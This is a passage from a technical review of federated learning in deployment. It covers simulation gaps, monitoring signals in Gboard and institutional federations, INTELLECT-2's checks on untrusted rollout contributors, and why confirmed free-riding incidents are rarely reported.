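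Later reviews report similar findings. *From Data to Deployment* (2026), a review of research on mobile networks, identifies nine studies that use federated learning, but in most of them training ran offline, ran on central machines that imitated a federation, or was only proposed. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds that most studies of reinforcement learning for connected devices also use simulated environments. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the move from simulation to physical systems as an open challenge for federated methods. The robots in *Beyond Easy Clients* (November 2026) navigate simulated arenas five meters across.

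Hafeez and colleagues propose a framework for robotic surgery, which they tested in a Python simulation of three hospitals, each with 100 synthetic samples. No patients or surgical robots took part. They report 60% less privacy leakage than with centralized training, and surgical precision within 1.5% of what centralized training achieved. They leave clinical validation and resistance to attacks to future work. Their design also gives the decryption key to a trusted server, so the encryption alone would not stop that server from reading a single hospital's update.

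Results from simulation may not hold on physical machines. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used supervised learning from human demonstrations to train robot arms at several sites. Federated training had matched centralized training in simulation, but on the physical arms it scored 55.0% against centralized training's 70.8% with two agents, and 43.3% against 67.8% with three. The sites differed in their tasks, lighting and camera positions. Although all the arms were the same model, one wrist joint had completely different ranges of motion in two sites' data. A detector tuned in simulation might therefore flag honest sites.

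### Federations of known institutions

Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pilots to Production* that three US nuclear security laboratories have trained language models on proprietary data spread across their sites. The laboratories exchange only model weights. The operators control who can connect, what may leave each site and which code may run there. These controls keep outsiders out, but they do not show whether a member did all the work expected for its update.

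Operators can also struggle to explain ordinary failures. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (2026) explains that each facility monitors only its own jobs, while the federated software records only its own events. No single party can therefore reconstruct a whole run, including how outdated each agent's update was or who caused a failure. Kotevska and colleagues describe a related experiment in which waiting times in the supercomputers' job queues varied unpredictably and could take up most of the training time. An update may therefore be late because a computer was busy rather than because an agent made little effort.

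The paper on the science cloud recommends a shared log format that covers participation, timing and the origin of each update. The format would help operators distinguish delays from missing work, but a dishonest site could still enter false information.

For hospitals, *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, monitoring for changes in performance, and limited releases that operators can reverse. It leaves testing the underlying trade-offs in realistic hospital federations to future work.

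### What Google keeps from its keyboard federation

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning to train models that suggest words and correct typing. Each phone is an agent. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes the underlying system, which at the time handled about 10 million active devices a day across several applications, all of which used supervised learning.

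The system gives its operators several signals:

| Signal | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | Modified phones or apps | Genuine phones that someone feeds false input |
| Device logs of training time, memory use and errors | Crashes and interrupted training | False training data |
| Number of devices accepted, rejected or lost in each round | Unusual participation | Harmful updates from devices that finish normally |
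| Averages and approximate percentiles of the devices' metrics | A general fall in accuracy | Harm to a small group |
| Tests before release and live comparisons | A worse finished model | Which devices caused the problem |

These signals have helped engineers find faults. Bonawitz and colleagues discovered from their logs that some phones were training when they should not have been, and that more phones were dropping out than expected. Normally, 6% to 10% drop out, so the server invites 30% more phones than it needs. A free-rider that completes every step of the protocol would not be counted as a dropout.

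Google deliberately gives up much of the information about individual phones. In the 2019 design, the server holds updates in memory only until it has combined them, so no log of individual updates exists. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), the service also discards attestation tokens and IP addresses before combining updates. The tokens contain no device identifiers, and the operating logs contain no persistent ones. The server therefore cannot keep a history of suspicious updates from each phone, which the more successful of Zheng and Chen's two detectors relied on.

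Without secure aggregation, the server software handles each update separately and could run a filter within the round, but under secure aggregation it receives only sums. The 2019 system splits large rounds into groups, runs secure aggregation in each group and combines the sums. The server could in principle compare the groups' sums, as FedGT does, but a group can contain hundreds of phones, so one free-rider would barely change its group's sum.

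### How little evidence one phone leaves

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty models, two of which also used secure aggregation. At least 6,500 phones took part in each round. To strengthen privacy, a timer on each phone made it wait two to six days before taking part again.

Training one US English model took 1,360 rounds, with an estimated 15 million eligible phones. The phones made about 8.8 million contributions, an average of 0.6 per eligible phone. No phone took part more than twice, so even if Google had kept every update with its sender's identity, it would have had at most two updates for judging any one phone.

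The published privacy guarantee also limits what anyone can learn from the noised models. Xu and colleagues measure privacy by a number called $\rho$, which was 0.25 for this model. Because the noise is Gaussian, this corresponds on the scale of Dong and colleagues to

$$\mu=\sqrt{2\rho}=\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71 .$$

At a 5% false positive rate, the probability of detecting a phone that always sent zeros instead of honest updates is then at most $\Phi(0.71-1.645)$, or about 17%. For an earlier US English model with $\rho=1.31$, it is at most about 49%. These limits apply to people who see only the noised models. The server also has the exact sum from each round, but that sum does not identify the sender.

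The guarantee covers only phones that follow the protocol. The waiting timer runs on the phone, so a modified phone could try to take part more often, and Google would have to rely on attestation to keep it out.

More detailed device logs would make low effort easier to notice, but they can weaken privacy. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021), for example, separates individual updates from sums collected over many rounds with the help of records of how often each user trained. Operators can use trusted hardware to collect monitoring data with less exposure. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built and deployed to compute statistics across large numbers of devices. These statistics can show how common a fault is without identifying the phones that have it.

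### Tests of the finished model

Google also compares new models with old ones in live use. The US English model above had 0.15% higher prediction accuracy than an earlier model trained without differential privacy, but users picked its suggested words 0.30% less often. A comparison this sensitive would reveal serious damage to the model as a whole, but not how many phones had done no work if the model still turned out well, as happened in the free-rider experiments of Fraboni and colleagues.

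Operators also can't identify the cause of a training failure from the failure alone. One version of the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds because an automatic method for setting the clipping limit failed. If nearly all phones had sent zeros, the accuracy curve could have looked much the same.

Average results can also hide damage to a small group. Oh and Bui (2026) argue in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that aggregation can mask bias, overconfidence and weakened safety behavior, and that the server lacks the local outputs needed to detect them. Their evidence is an analysis of existing benchmarks, not reports of incidents. Honest agents can cause all of these problems, so even a clear fall in quality for one group would not prove an attack.

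Google's release tests would protect users less in reinforcement learning. Gboard does not use the unfinished model to make suggestions during federated training, so engineers can reject a bad model before it reaches users. In the hospital example, doctors treat patients with the unfinished policy in every round because the hospitals need new trajectories from it. A test at the end of training would be too late for those patients, so the server would have to test each new policy in a simulator before sending it out.

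### How INTELLECT-2 checked untrusted contributors

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run on real, distributed machines that accepted outside contributors. The company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics and programming problems. Contributors used the current model to generate attempted solutions, called rollouts, which are trajectories made of text. They uploaded the rollouts, and trusted machines used them to compute the updates.

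This is the older arrangement in which agents upload their trajectories, so it is not federated learning in the sense used here. It does deal with the same temptation to save effort. Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. A contributor could save work by using a smaller model, cutting answers short or choosing easy problems. Trusted validators looked for these shortcuts in several ways:

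1. **Choice of problems:** a fixed formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determines which problems the contributor must attempt. The validator repeats the calculation.
2. **Correct model:** the contributor's software records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values after every 32 tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes. The validator runs the submitted text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints.
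3. **Complete answers:** an answer must either reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%.
4. **Honest sampling:** the validator checks how probable the chosen tokens were under the correct model. If a smaller model wrote the text, an unusual number of tokens will have probabilities near zero.
5. **Valid files:** rewards and other reported numbers must lie within set limits, and the training software must be able to read the file.

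The fingerprints slow contributors down by about 1%. Checking can be up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, because the validator can process a finished answer all at once, while the contributor has to produce it one token at a time. Validators saved work by checking random samples of submissions, and they typically finished within a minute.

If a file fails a validator's check, the system rejects it, penalizes the contributor and removes their machine from the run. Contributors do not know in advance which files validators will check. Suppose faking a file saves a contributor \$1 and getting caught costs \$50. If every checked fake fails, cheating loses money on average once validators check more than 2% of files.

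The number of rejected files would overstate the number of cheaters, because honest contributors' files can be rejected too. If the model gives the stop marker a probability of 5% at some point in an answer, honest sampling will choose it there one time in 20, and the answer will then fail the third check. The system also usually rejects or discards rollouts from outdated versions of the model, which an honest contributor with a slow connection may submit.

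The reward check is weaker than the others. Contributors' machines ran the submitted programs against tests and assigned a task reward of 1 to correct solutions and 0 to incorrect ones. A contributor who reported 1 for a wrong answer would stay within the permitted limits. A validator could catch this by grading the answer again, since it has the problem, the answer and the tests.

### Why these checks need visible rollouts

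Validators can check this work because they see the whole trajectory, including the problem and every token of the answer, and can repeat the relevant calculations with the same model. The environment consists of problems with known answers or tests, so it contains no events that only the contributor observed.

If agents keep their trajectories local, as they did in Chen and colleagues' simulated federation of language-model agents, the server cannot run these checks. The agents would have to prove the same facts cryptographically or use trusted hardware.

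Even if a validator could see a hospital's trajectories, it could not detect a plausible invented record, because it cannot reproduce a patient's response to a drug.

INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that an open run can check work done inside a computer without much extra computation. The method is easiest to apply to public simulators, games and problems that can be graded automatically.

### What the lack of reported incidents shows

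The operators' accounts above describe software faults, delays and lost connections, but no confirmed case of free-riding or poisoning in a live federation. Research on attacks is plentiful. For *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) searched research databases, screened about 2,000 papers and selected 217. Such databases are useful for finding new attacks and defenses but are unlikely to contain operators' private incident reports.

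There are economic reasons to expect free-riding. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, consider it unrealistic to assume that participants in real distributed systems will follow the rules regardless of their own interests. It is reasonable to expect free-riding where participation takes substantial effort or resources, but this argument does not show how often it happens. The owner of a phone that trains automatically while charging has little reason to cheat, but a hospital that must record every hour of treatment has more to gain from cheating.

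The lack of public cases says little unless operators would probably detect free-riding and report it. Suppose that 20 federations each contain a free-rider, that each operator has a 10% chance of detecting it, and that operators publish 10% of the cases they detect. The probability that the public hears of no case is

$$(1-0.1\times0.1)^{20}\approx 0.82 .$$

If no federation contained a free-rider, the probability of no reports would be 1, assuming no false reports. An absence of reports is therefore almost as likely with 20 free-riders as with none. If operators detected 90% of cases and published half of those, the probability of no reports with 20 free-riders would fall to about one in 156,000, and an absence of reports would be strong evidence that free-riding was rare.

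An operator that suspects a particular agent would still need access to private records to rule out unusual data or a broken sensor. The operator may also prefer not to publicize an attack or accuse a partner.

An operator could measure its detection rate by adding test agents that send zero updates and counting how many its monitoring flags. If it added 60 independent test agents and flagged none, it could conclude with 95% confidence that it detects fewer than about 5% of such free-riders. The test would also need agents known to be honest for comparison, because a monitor that flagged every agent would catch all 60.
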